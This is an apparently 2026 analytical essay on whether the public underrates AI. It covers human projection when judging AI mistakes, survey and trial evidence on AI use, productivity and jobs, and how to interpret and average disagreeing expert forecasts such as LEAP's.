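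People's guesses about what a model can do, based on a few examples, can make a better system worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who judges the weaker model correctly gives it only arithmetic, and it is always right. A user who sees the stronger model solve multivariable problems may trust it with all three subjects. If the subjects come up equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong.

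To check whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them against the beliefs that BERT predicted:

Score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Each α corresponds to how sure a person must be that the model is right before using it, which is at least 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers divided each total by the highest one possible, so a perfect match would score 1.

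| Model | Score at the 50% threshold | Score at the 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (small) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (largest version) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the gaps in the last column are tiny. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 means that they would have given those answers about a 62% chance of being right, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. Being wrong less often also barely raises GPT-4's score. It is safer to conclude that people were bad at predicting every model's failures, and that they did no better with more capable models.

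### One easy mistake, read two ways

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people generalize this way because they assume a test-taker has a single level of ability and each task has a single level of difficulty. Under this assumption, failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, and succeeding at a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. People then apply the same reasoning to AI, judging a task's difficulty by how hard it is for humans, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection.

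Suppose an AI system gets 80% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones right. A person who has never seen it work thinks it is either strong, getting 98% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, or weak, getting 70% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right. The person puts the chance that it is strong at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1.

Then the system gets an easy question wrong. Strong test-takers miss 2% of easy questions and weak ones miss 30%, so the mistake is 15 times as likely to come from a weak one. The odds that the system is strong fall from 4:1 to 4:15, or a 21% chance. The person now expects it to get 0.21 × 70% + 0.79 × 20%, or about 31%, of hard questions right. The table shows the same calculation for other first impressions.

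| What the person has seen | Expected on easy questions | Expected on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 60% |
| One easy failure | 76% | 31% |
| One hard failure | 87% | 50% |
| One hard success | 96% | 67% |
| True success rate | 80% | 90% |

Someone who knew the true rates would expect the system to fail one easy question in five, so this failure would not change their estimates. Someone who knew only that the system's results on easy and hard questions were unrelated would lower their estimate for easy questions and keep their estimate for hard ones. The person in the example goes from 12 points too high on easy questions to 4 points too low, but their error on hard questions grows from 30 points to 59.

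More experience doesn't necessarily help. If this person asks 20 easy questions and gets 16 right answers, they become about 98% sure that the system is weak and expect it to get 21% of hard questions right. If they instead watch it get 18 of 20 hard questions right, they become certain that it is strong and expect it to get 98% of easy ones right. A finer scale of ability would make these errors smaller, but they would be in the same direction, because no test-taker on such a scale does better on hard questions than on easy ones.

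### What people did in experiments

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT on 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, and did about as well on problems people found hard as on those they found easy. They then asked 911 people to estimate its chance of solving individual problems. The average estimate was 80%, but people gave it about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. In a poll that asked only how often ChatGPT gets math problems right, these people would have seemed well calibrated.

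Participants also saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem and then revised their estimate for a hard one. As the theory predicts, failure on an easy problem lowered their estimates more than failure on a hard one, but only by about five points, judging by the published regression. The worked example exaggerates how harshly people judge an easy mistake by putting this difference at 19 points. The difference between success on a hard problem and success on an easy one was larger, about 13 points.

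The theory also predicts that people who project completely will use AI for everything or for nothing, since they think that whoever is better at one kind of task must be better at the other. In another experiment, people assigned 60 math problems to either a human or an AI and saw the result each time. Humans were better at the easy problems (78% to 66%) and the AI at the hard ones (66% to 23%). When the AI had a name and was presented as humanlike, 34% of people ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". Only 117 people took part in this version. Most people in both groups (55% and 73%) chose the best arrangement, using the AI only for hard problems, so complete projection doesn't describe most people after 60 examples.

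People also judge a system by how strange its mistakes look. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents in the US five real exchanges with Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. One group saw useless answers that a person might plausibly have given, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. The other group saw equally useless but odder answers, such as a recommendation for baby food. The second group's estimates of how often Dewey is right fell 80% more than the first group's, and 39% of the second group asked for a link to the chatbot afterward, compared with 49% of the first. Few people went on to use it, about 6 in the second group and 15 in the first.

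It is less clear whether they were wrong to react this way. Dewey looks for the closest match in a stock of answers that people have checked, so an odd reply means that the matching failed and is weak evidence about its other answers. But participants couldn't be expected to know that. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias, because assuming that an AI resembles a person may be a reasonable starting point when people have so little information.

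### Has anything changed with newer systems?

These experiments used GPT-4 and older models, so their figures don't describe current systems. The most direct recent test, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker effect. In it, 577 US adults watched a tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

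People who had seen easy failures bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance. But easy failures did lower people's general opinion of how useful AI is more than hard ones did. In an unplanned analysis, easy failures also reduced bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. If that holds up, projection may be strongest in people with the least idea of what to expect.

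Anthis and colleagues suggest that strange mistakes matter less when their pattern is easy to learn, as it was here. People rely on a calculator, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do.

The bids also show a different kind of miscalibration, in that people distinguished too little between a tool that worked nine times in ten and one that worked half the time, and undervalued the better tool most. A risk-neutral person who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would bid 45 cents after one failure, 35 after three and 25 after five. The actual averages were 27, 24 and 21. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected to do worse than the demonstration. But if that explained the 27 cents, the same proportional discount would have made the last bid about 15.

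AI systems' abilities are still uneven. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers that a model may define a metaphor correctly and still fail to recognize one, which nobody would expect of a person. But the gaps are closing on some tests. For example, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply during 2026.

As easy failures become rarer, projection should lead people to underrate AI systems more and overrate them less. Suppose the system in the worked example now gets 99% of both easy and hard questions right. Someone who asks it only easy questions will see almost no mistakes and decide that it is strong. They will be right about the easy questions but will still expect it to get only 70% of the hard ones.

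### Does the account predict which way people will be wrong?

If people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks humans do, we can predict where they will misjudge it from which tasks are hard for AI and which tasks they have seen it do. Where human difficulty is a poor guide to AI's success, people should overrate AI on tasks that are easy for humans and underrate it on hard ones. This account doesn't predict whether people will overrate or underrate AI overall, and in the math experiment they did neither.

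How hard a task is for people can also be a good guide to how well an AI system will do it. On METR's software tasks, AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, at least beyond about half an hour. Someone who sees a system fail at a one-hour task is right to expect it to do worse on an eight-hour one.

Projection doesn't explain all the evidence. It should lead people to overrate AI at driving, which is easy for most adults, but driving was the task on which the US public's opinion of AI fell furthest below the experts' in Pew's 2024 survey. Projection probably doesn't explain low expectations of AI's forecasting either. Vafa and colleagues found that most answers don't affect what people think about unrelated questions, so a chatbot's spelling mistake shouldn't make someone doubt its predictions about elections. Projection also doesn't explain why people believe a wrong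 answer in front of them, since they aren't guessing about a different task.

The beliefs of people who have never used AI are the hardest to explain, because these people have no experience of their own to generalize from. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory explains how their doubts could last. Someone who never gives AI a task never sees it succeed, so they get no evidence against even a very pessimistic belief about its ability. But the theory takes the initial belief as given. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that people underrate AI where it is new and practitioners are skeptical, but this doesn't explain where the skepticism came from.

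Non-users may generalize from other people's examples. ChatGPT's failure to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" became famous because a child could do it, while a correct answer would have attracted little attention. If most of the failures that reach non-users are of this kind, they see the type of evidence that most lowers expectations among people who judge AI as they would judge a person. Distrust of AI companies or a general dislike of new technology could produce the same doubts without any examples. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking non-users which AI successes and failures they have heard about, and then how well they think AI would do on a set of easy and hard tasks.

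## Do figures on use, productivity and jobs support the doubters?

Economy-wide statistics are a better test than personal experience of the claim that AI isn't useful in practice, because they don't depend on which AI answers a person has seen. They give the doubters some support, though they are a poor guide to what AI can do. Americans use generative AI for only about one in twenty work hours, and large gains on single tasks shrink a lot before they reach finished products or profits.

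The argument mixes up ability, use, output and value. Suppose an AI system can write a working payment page for a website, which is an ability. Use is whether a programmer asks it to, output is whether the company releases more software as a result, and value is whether customers or owners are better off. Each depends partly on the one before it, but a large gain in one may lead to only a small gain in the next.

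### How many people and companies use AI?

The largest figures on AI use are for individuals. In October 2025 Sam Altman said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population. In the US, 60.8% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026 and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs, according to a nationally representative online survey reported by Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

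The share of businesses using AI is lower. Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of US businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* collects the results, which show the share rising from 17.8% in mid-December 2025 to 22.4% in early August 2026 and 24.6% by early October. These figures count all businesses equally, regardless of size. In the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which covers last winter, the share was 18% of firms but 32% when weighted by number of employees.

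Other sources give much higher figures. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service by September 2026. That figure comes from Ramp, a corporate card company, whose customers are probably quicker than most businesses to buy software. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) takes its figure from a survey of small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training program, a group even less like the average firm.

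The figures of 25% and 86% can both be accurate for the businesses they cover, so doubters and enthusiasts can each quote one that supports their view. The Census figure is the best one for US businesses as a whole, because the others cover only the customers or alumni of one company.

Even the Census figures need care, because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", which would leave out a company that used AI only for its accounts. It now asks about AI used in "any of its business functions". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, points out that the share of companies with at least 250 employees using AI was about 12% in September 2025 and about 30% by February 2026, and that the two figures aren't comparable. An investment firm's chart of the old series had seemed to show large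 companies cutting back on AI in the summer of 2025. Under the new question, the share for companies with at least 250 employees reached about 40% by October 2026.

The wording changed again that month, when an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". This time the overall share hardly moved, going from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%.

Businesses have forecast their own use of AI fairly well. Last winter they expected 22% of firms to be using it within six months, and by July nearly 22% were. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that their plans for the first half of 2025 were also about right. This is easier to forecast than most things because a business knows its own plans.

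### One work hour in twenty

The Harvard tracker estimates that US workers used generative AI during 5.3% of work hours in August 2026. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), the economists behind the tracker, call adoption "widespread but shallow". The share of workers who use AI is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations, but it reaches half in fewer than 3% of job tasks, according to a summary from the St. Louis Fed.

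Records of computer activity also show light use. Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) reports that ActivTrak, a monitoring software company, found that 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. The software may miss AI that runs inside other programs.

LEAP's median expert forecast 18% for the share of work hours in 2030, and the median member of its US public sample forecast 10%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put a similar question to economists, whose median forecast was 10.1%, almost the same as the public's.

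The result so far depends on the quarter chosen. Assisted hours rose from about 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the spring of 2026, then fell to 5.3% in August. The table extends both trends from November 2024 to the end of 2030.

| Assumption about growth | Trend to spring 2026 | Trend to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of points every year | 13% | 8% |
| Same percentage every year | 23% | 10% |

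The public's forecast of 10% and the experts' 18% both fall within this range, so neither group is clearly wrong yet. The experts also seem to be on the path they expected. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market page, gives their median forecasts as 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. But they expected a ninefold increase from an outdated starting value of 2%, and the same increase from 4.1% would give 37%. The public's more modest forecast of the speed of adoption looks at least as good as the experts'.

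The August fall could be noise in a survey that relies on people's memory of the previous week. It could also come partly from a flaw in the measure, which counts very little assisted time when a worker spends two minutes instructing an AI agent that then works alone for an hour. Reported time savings fell only from 2.2% to 2.1% of work hours over the same period.

### What people say they save, and what a stopwatch records

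A 2.1% saving in working time is about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI. The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* reports that the researchers put the productivity gain at about 5%, which is roughly the result of dividing 2.1% by the 40.5% share of workers who use AI.

Even if these reports are accurate, the gain would be hard to see in national statistics because ordinary swings in productivity are larger. The share of hours saved has risen by about half a percentage point since late 2024, or 0.3 points a year. If people filled every saved minute with equally productive work, US output per hour would grow about 0.3 points a year faster than its usual rate of around 2%.

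People expected AI to save far more time on small tasks than it did, and self-reports may also be wrong on longer ones. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, most an hour or two long, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

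The trial is strong evidence that skilled people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work. It is weaker evidence about AI's usefulness in general, because the developers knew their projects extremely well and used AI tools from early 2025.

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 but called its results an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% as a proven gain.

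The main problem was that the experiment required developers to do some tasks without AI, and many no longer wanted to. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time on half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, because doing them by hand would be tedious, the experiment will show no saving.

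So the figures of 18% and 4% are probably too low. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher for the missing developers and tasks, and that developers were likely gaining more by early 2026 than a year earlier. But refusing to work without AI doesn't prove a gain, since the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping when it wasn't.

Respondents to a METR (2026) survey in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. Yet in March 2025, the developers in METR's trial were slower with AI. The survey covered different people and asked about value, not time, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR thinks may be because they had past findings like the trial's in mind.

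### Why faster coding doesn't mean much more software

Programming is among the fields that use AI most, so gains should appear there first. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize AI-written code and estimated that, in the US, AI writes 29% of new functions (small units of a program) in the popular programming language Python.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who started using AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the amount of code developers saved to their projects by 40%. The total gain was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. But software releases rose by only about 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the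 number of new apps rose moderately and total app usage didn't rise.

Their explanation is that human work limits the whole process. Someone has to decide what to build, check the code and persuade people to use the product. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity would be 0 for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless, and very large for two brands of the same nail.

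A standard formula from economics shows what 0.25 implies. If AI-assisted coding and human work matter equally, and both start at 1, then:

Output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25. The equal weights are an assumption made here for illustration.

| Coding | Human work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 (a 180% gain) | 1 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
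| 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.80 |

Nearly tripling coding raises output by 24%, close to the measured 30%. Increasing coding tenfold instead adds almost nothing more. In this example, a far more capable AI system would look barely more useful than a mediocre one unless people also got more of the other work done.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) describes such a limit at one company. Under a "2x" mandate, AI came to write about 90% of the company's pull requests (proposed code changes). Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of developers reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed more of them.

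The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly, which counts against the view that AI code is mostly junk. It doesn't prove the code is good, since developers undo only the mistakes they notice, and possibly nobody looked closely at code that skipped human review. The number of pull requests is also an unreliable measure of output, because splitting one change into three triples the count.

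### Profits

Companies have trouble showing financial gains from AI. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function, but only 37% reported a positive effect on operating profit, according to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026). The 37% share was flat from the year before, while the share of organizations with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40%.

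This is probably the doubters' best statistic on value. More companies are using AI more heavily, but no more of them report a financial benefit. The answers are managers' impressions, though, and a company that saves a few minutes per employee may be unable to trace the savings to its profits. Competition can also pass the benefit to customers. If every accounting firm works faster with AI and cuts its prices, clients gain and the firms' profits stay the same.

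### Fewer jobs?

The public's expectations about jobs suggest some confidence in AI's capabilities. In Pew's 2024 survey, 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. People who expect this probably don't think AI is useless, although they could believe that employers will replace people with something worse.

So far there is little sign of mass job loss. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* cites a Census finding that only 2% reported job cuts because of AI, while two-thirds of the firms using it did so mainly to help workers with their tasks. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of the owners using AI said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them. Surveys like these could easily miss jobs that companies decided not to fill.

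Young workers may be the exception. According to a review by Karger and colleagues, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. In August 2026 the economists put the gap at 19% but still found no widespread displacement.

Economists dispute whether AI caused the gap. If it did, the drop should be larger at companies that adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar drop among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. Some other change in demand for these workers might explain it. However, workers often use AI without their employer's involvement, which would make it harder to compare companies that adopted AI with those that didn't. A company might also stop hiring juniors before it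 adopts AI because of what it expects AI to do later.

Wages don't settle the question either. Davis found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI has lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022. Wages there haven't fallen, though one would expect them to if AI were simply replacing people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that wages in exposed jobs rose as employment fell, perhaps because companies kept fewer but more experienced workers.

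### What economists, forecasters and the public expect

The paper by Karger and colleagues, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in March 2026, is the most direct comparison of what different groups expect AI to do to the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Participants forecast economic figures for 2030 and 2050, first without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, then under scenarios much like LEAP's in which progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid.

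The table shows each group's median forecasts. The paper combines company employees and policy researchers into one group, "AI experts". Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and yearly economic growth had averaged 2.4%.

| Group | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Participation, 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
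|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 62.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The groups nearly agree about 2030, and all of them expect an economy much like today's. The economists expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% with rapid progress, well below the 10% to 20% that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested AI could cause within five years. The public was no more pessimistic than the specialists about jobs, which is surprising given the Pew result. The two results are consistent if people who predict "fewer jobs" often mean somewhat fewer. A fall in labor force participation from 62.6% to 60% by 2050 would count as fewer jobs in that sense, and the economists attributed much of the decline they expected to an aging population.

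The samples are a weakness. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, and the economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference to the results.

The economists expected modest growth even though, on average, they gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Their most common reason was that new technologies take time to affect the economy. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably, because businesses had to reorganize around them. The economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips.

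Karger and colleagues also measured the sources of the experts' disagreement, and conclude that experts disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable it will be. Even when economists all assumed rapid progress, their pooled forecasts for participation in 2050 ran from about 45% to 65%. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people mostly agree on the economics and disagree about AI's abilities. The difference may arise because his account covers people who expect far more dramatic progress than most of these economists do.

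### What a doubter can fairly cite

Doubters have good evidence that AI use is shallow, that people's reports of time saved are unreliable, and that much of the gain in coding disappears before it reaches users. The McKinsey figure is fair evidence that most companies can't yet show a profit from AI. Anyone who says AI has already transformed the US economy has to explain these results.

None of this shows that the systems are weak. Bick and colleagues found that people who do very similar work differ greatly in whether they use AI. The same products are on sale to all of them, so differences in AI's ability can't explain much of that variation. Habits, employers' rules and distrust are likelier causes, and they could limit the use of a very capable system just as easily.

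The 2025 METR trial comes closest to evidence that AI has weak abilities, because it compared the same kind of work done with and without AI. Doubters can cite it as evidence about experienced developers using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. To make the same claim about current systems, they would need a new trial that developers are willing to finish.

Low output could be evidence against AI's ability if nothing else were limiting output. For example, a company might have AI write and check code, have plenty of people to decide what to build, and still release no more software than before. But the companies in these studies were short of human time at one step or another. The company that He and colleagues followed got around part of its shortage by letting nearly a third of its code changes go through without human review. The same AI ability can therefore produce more output,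 and possibly more mistakes, once a company changes its rules.

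## What should public views be measured against when experts disagree?

To say that the public underrates AI, we need a better view to compare theirs with. The usual choice is the median expert estimate, which doesn't show how much experts disagree. We could also use the forecasters with the best records, the continuation of past trends, or what actually happens. None of these standards works for every question, and we can't yet use any of them to determine when general AI will arrive. But some public beliefs are mistaken by all of them.

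### How far apart the experts are

The table shows when some well-informed people expect AI to match humans at most mental work, or to reach a major milestone on the way. Murphy and colleagues collected the company leaders' predictions, all from 2025.

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
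| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI that a leading company would give up its human programmers to keep | 2027 or 2028 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI | Probably before January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Perhaps 2030 to 2035 |
| Median superforecaster, LEAP, 2026 | AGI, as LEAP defines it | 2047 |
| Median expert, LEAP, 2026 | AGI, as LEAP defines it | 2050 |

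Differing definitions explain some of the spread. Kokotajlo's milestone covers only programming, and his forecast, made in 2026, assumes that nothing like regulation slows development. But Amodei's description is about as demanding as LEAP's definition, and his date is more than 20 years earlier.

LEAP's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Under that assumption, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' forecast as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without the assumption, the chance reaches 50% only when the forecast reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That happens about halfway between those dates, around 2057.

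Experts have drawn opposite conclusions from the same few years of AI development. One LEAP panelist wrote that nothing since ChatGPT's release justified expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the progress since then "qualitatively immense". A third dismissed the idea of rapid progress by 2030 as "unhinged".

Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the spread in forecasts comes from disagreement like this and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their own uncertainty contributes a variance of 5², or 25. Each forecast is 10 points from their average of 20%, so disagreement contributes 10², or 100. Disagreement accounts for 100 of the total variance of 125, or 80%.

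Across LEAP's questions, disagreement among the experts accounted for 51% of the variance in their forecasts, so about half the variance would remain if they all agreed. The share differs by question and forecast year. For work hours, it was 35% for 2025 and 47% for 2030. For AI-discovered drugs, it was 59% for 2027 and 52% for 2040.

### What does an average of experts mean?

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030, and another gives 90%. Their average is 50%, which neither of them believes. It also doesn't mean the evidence is evenly balanced, since both forecasters think it is lopsided.

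The 50% is the right probability for an outsider who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to understand the situation. If the outsider learns that the first forecaster is three times as likely as the second to understand it, the probability becomes ¾ × 10% + ¼ × 90%, or 30%. This 50% is also less stable than the 50% for a coin toss. Good evidence about which forecaster is right could move the outsider most of the way to 10% or 90%, but nothing we could easily learn would change the odds on the coin.

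Averages can also be too cautious. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, see separate pieces of evidence, and correctly arrive at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds, 7:3 by 7:3, to get 49:9, or 84%. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their way of combining well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one.

They use pooling mainly to describe the range of opinion. They fit a curve to each expert's three percentiles and then mix the curves. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the mixture runs from about 7% to 35%, which is wider than the typical expert's range of 9% to 28%. The ends of the mixture are less reliable because they depend on the shape of the fitted curves beyond the percentiles the experts gave.

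When experts are estimating small probabilities, their average view depends heavily on the method of averaging. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the skeptical group at 0.12%. The ordinary average of the two figures is 10%. Multiplying the two groups' odds and taking the square root, another common method, gives 1.7%. The choice of method therefore changes the "average expert view" of this risk sixfold.

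Philosophers disagree about how experts should respond to such disputes. On the conciliatory view, you should move toward the opinion of someone who disagrees with you if they are as well informed and careful as you are, because you have no independent reason to think the mistake is theirs. On the steadfast view, you may keep your opinion if you in fact interpreted the evidence better. Most laypeople haven't worked through the evidence themselves, so they can't use the steadfast argument and have a stronger reason than the experts to hold a view somewhere between the experts' positions.

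Discussion doesn't always lead experts to agree. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and domain experts first made forecasts alone, then talked within their own groups, and finally debated in mixed groups. They still disagreed substantially, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The paper treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, but accepts that its forecasts may be wrong.

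### The case for the median expert

The median expert is a sensible starting point. Individual errors partly cancel out in a median, which is why the XPT's medians were much more accurate than its typical participants. LEAP's experts are also the people a government would likely consult, and their profession matters little.

A median can't cancel an error that nearly everyone makes, though, as the XPT's forecasts of AI benchmarks showed. The median also depends on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Quoting only the 2047 date makes the researchers seem to expect advanced AI much sooner than their other answer implies. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*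 recommends combining the answers to both questions and showing the middle half of individual responses, which earlier charts didn't do.

A group's median forecast can also move without anyone changing their mind, because different people are forecasting. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) therefore follows named individuals. LEAP avoids most of this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly.

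A more basic objection is that experts may know no more than anyone else about when advanced AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala reported in 2012 that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes a popular argument for ignoring experts, but it doesn't show that their predictions are accurate.

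### When a percentage of experts is not a probability

Expert forecasts are easy to misread, as LEAP's question about three scenarios for AI progress shows. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress.

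Critics pointed out that a share of people is different from a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win the election. According to *Projecting Confidence* (2021), a study of election coverage, voters get a different impression of how close the race is, and of whether their vote matters, from forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning than from estimates of vote share.

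To answer LEAP's question well, a panelist would have to imagine how the panel would vote if progress is rapid and how it would vote if it isn't, then average the two vote shares, weighting each by how likely that future is. The table shows three people with very different beliefs.

| Chance of rapid progress | Panelists choosing "rapid" if it happens | Panelists choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Best answer |
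|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 55% | 2% | 23.2% |

All three would answer about 23%, even though one thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as another does. Averaging is the best strategy if the institute scores the answers by squared error, as it does for estimates of this kind. But few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. At least one participating superforecaster later said they had misread the question, so the 23% probably mixes answers to different questions.

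The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that the report's main findings rest on several pieces of evidence, so this one question has little effect on them. That seems right, since most of LEAP's questions are about quantities such as benchmark scores. But the scenario question comes closest to what many readers want to know.

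The critics also objected to the scenarios. In the "slow" one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less than this still had to count "slow" as the best match. Murphy and colleagues described the slow scenario as progress leveling off near current abilities, which understates the progress it involves. But some panelists thought in 2025 that AI had already reached it, so the experts disagreed about the present as well as the future.

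This dispute also affects the comparison with the public, whose average answer for the rapid scenario was 26%. The three-point gap doesn't establish that the public thought rapid progress more likely than the experts did, because the public may have had a different idea of how the panel would vote.

### The forecasters with the best record

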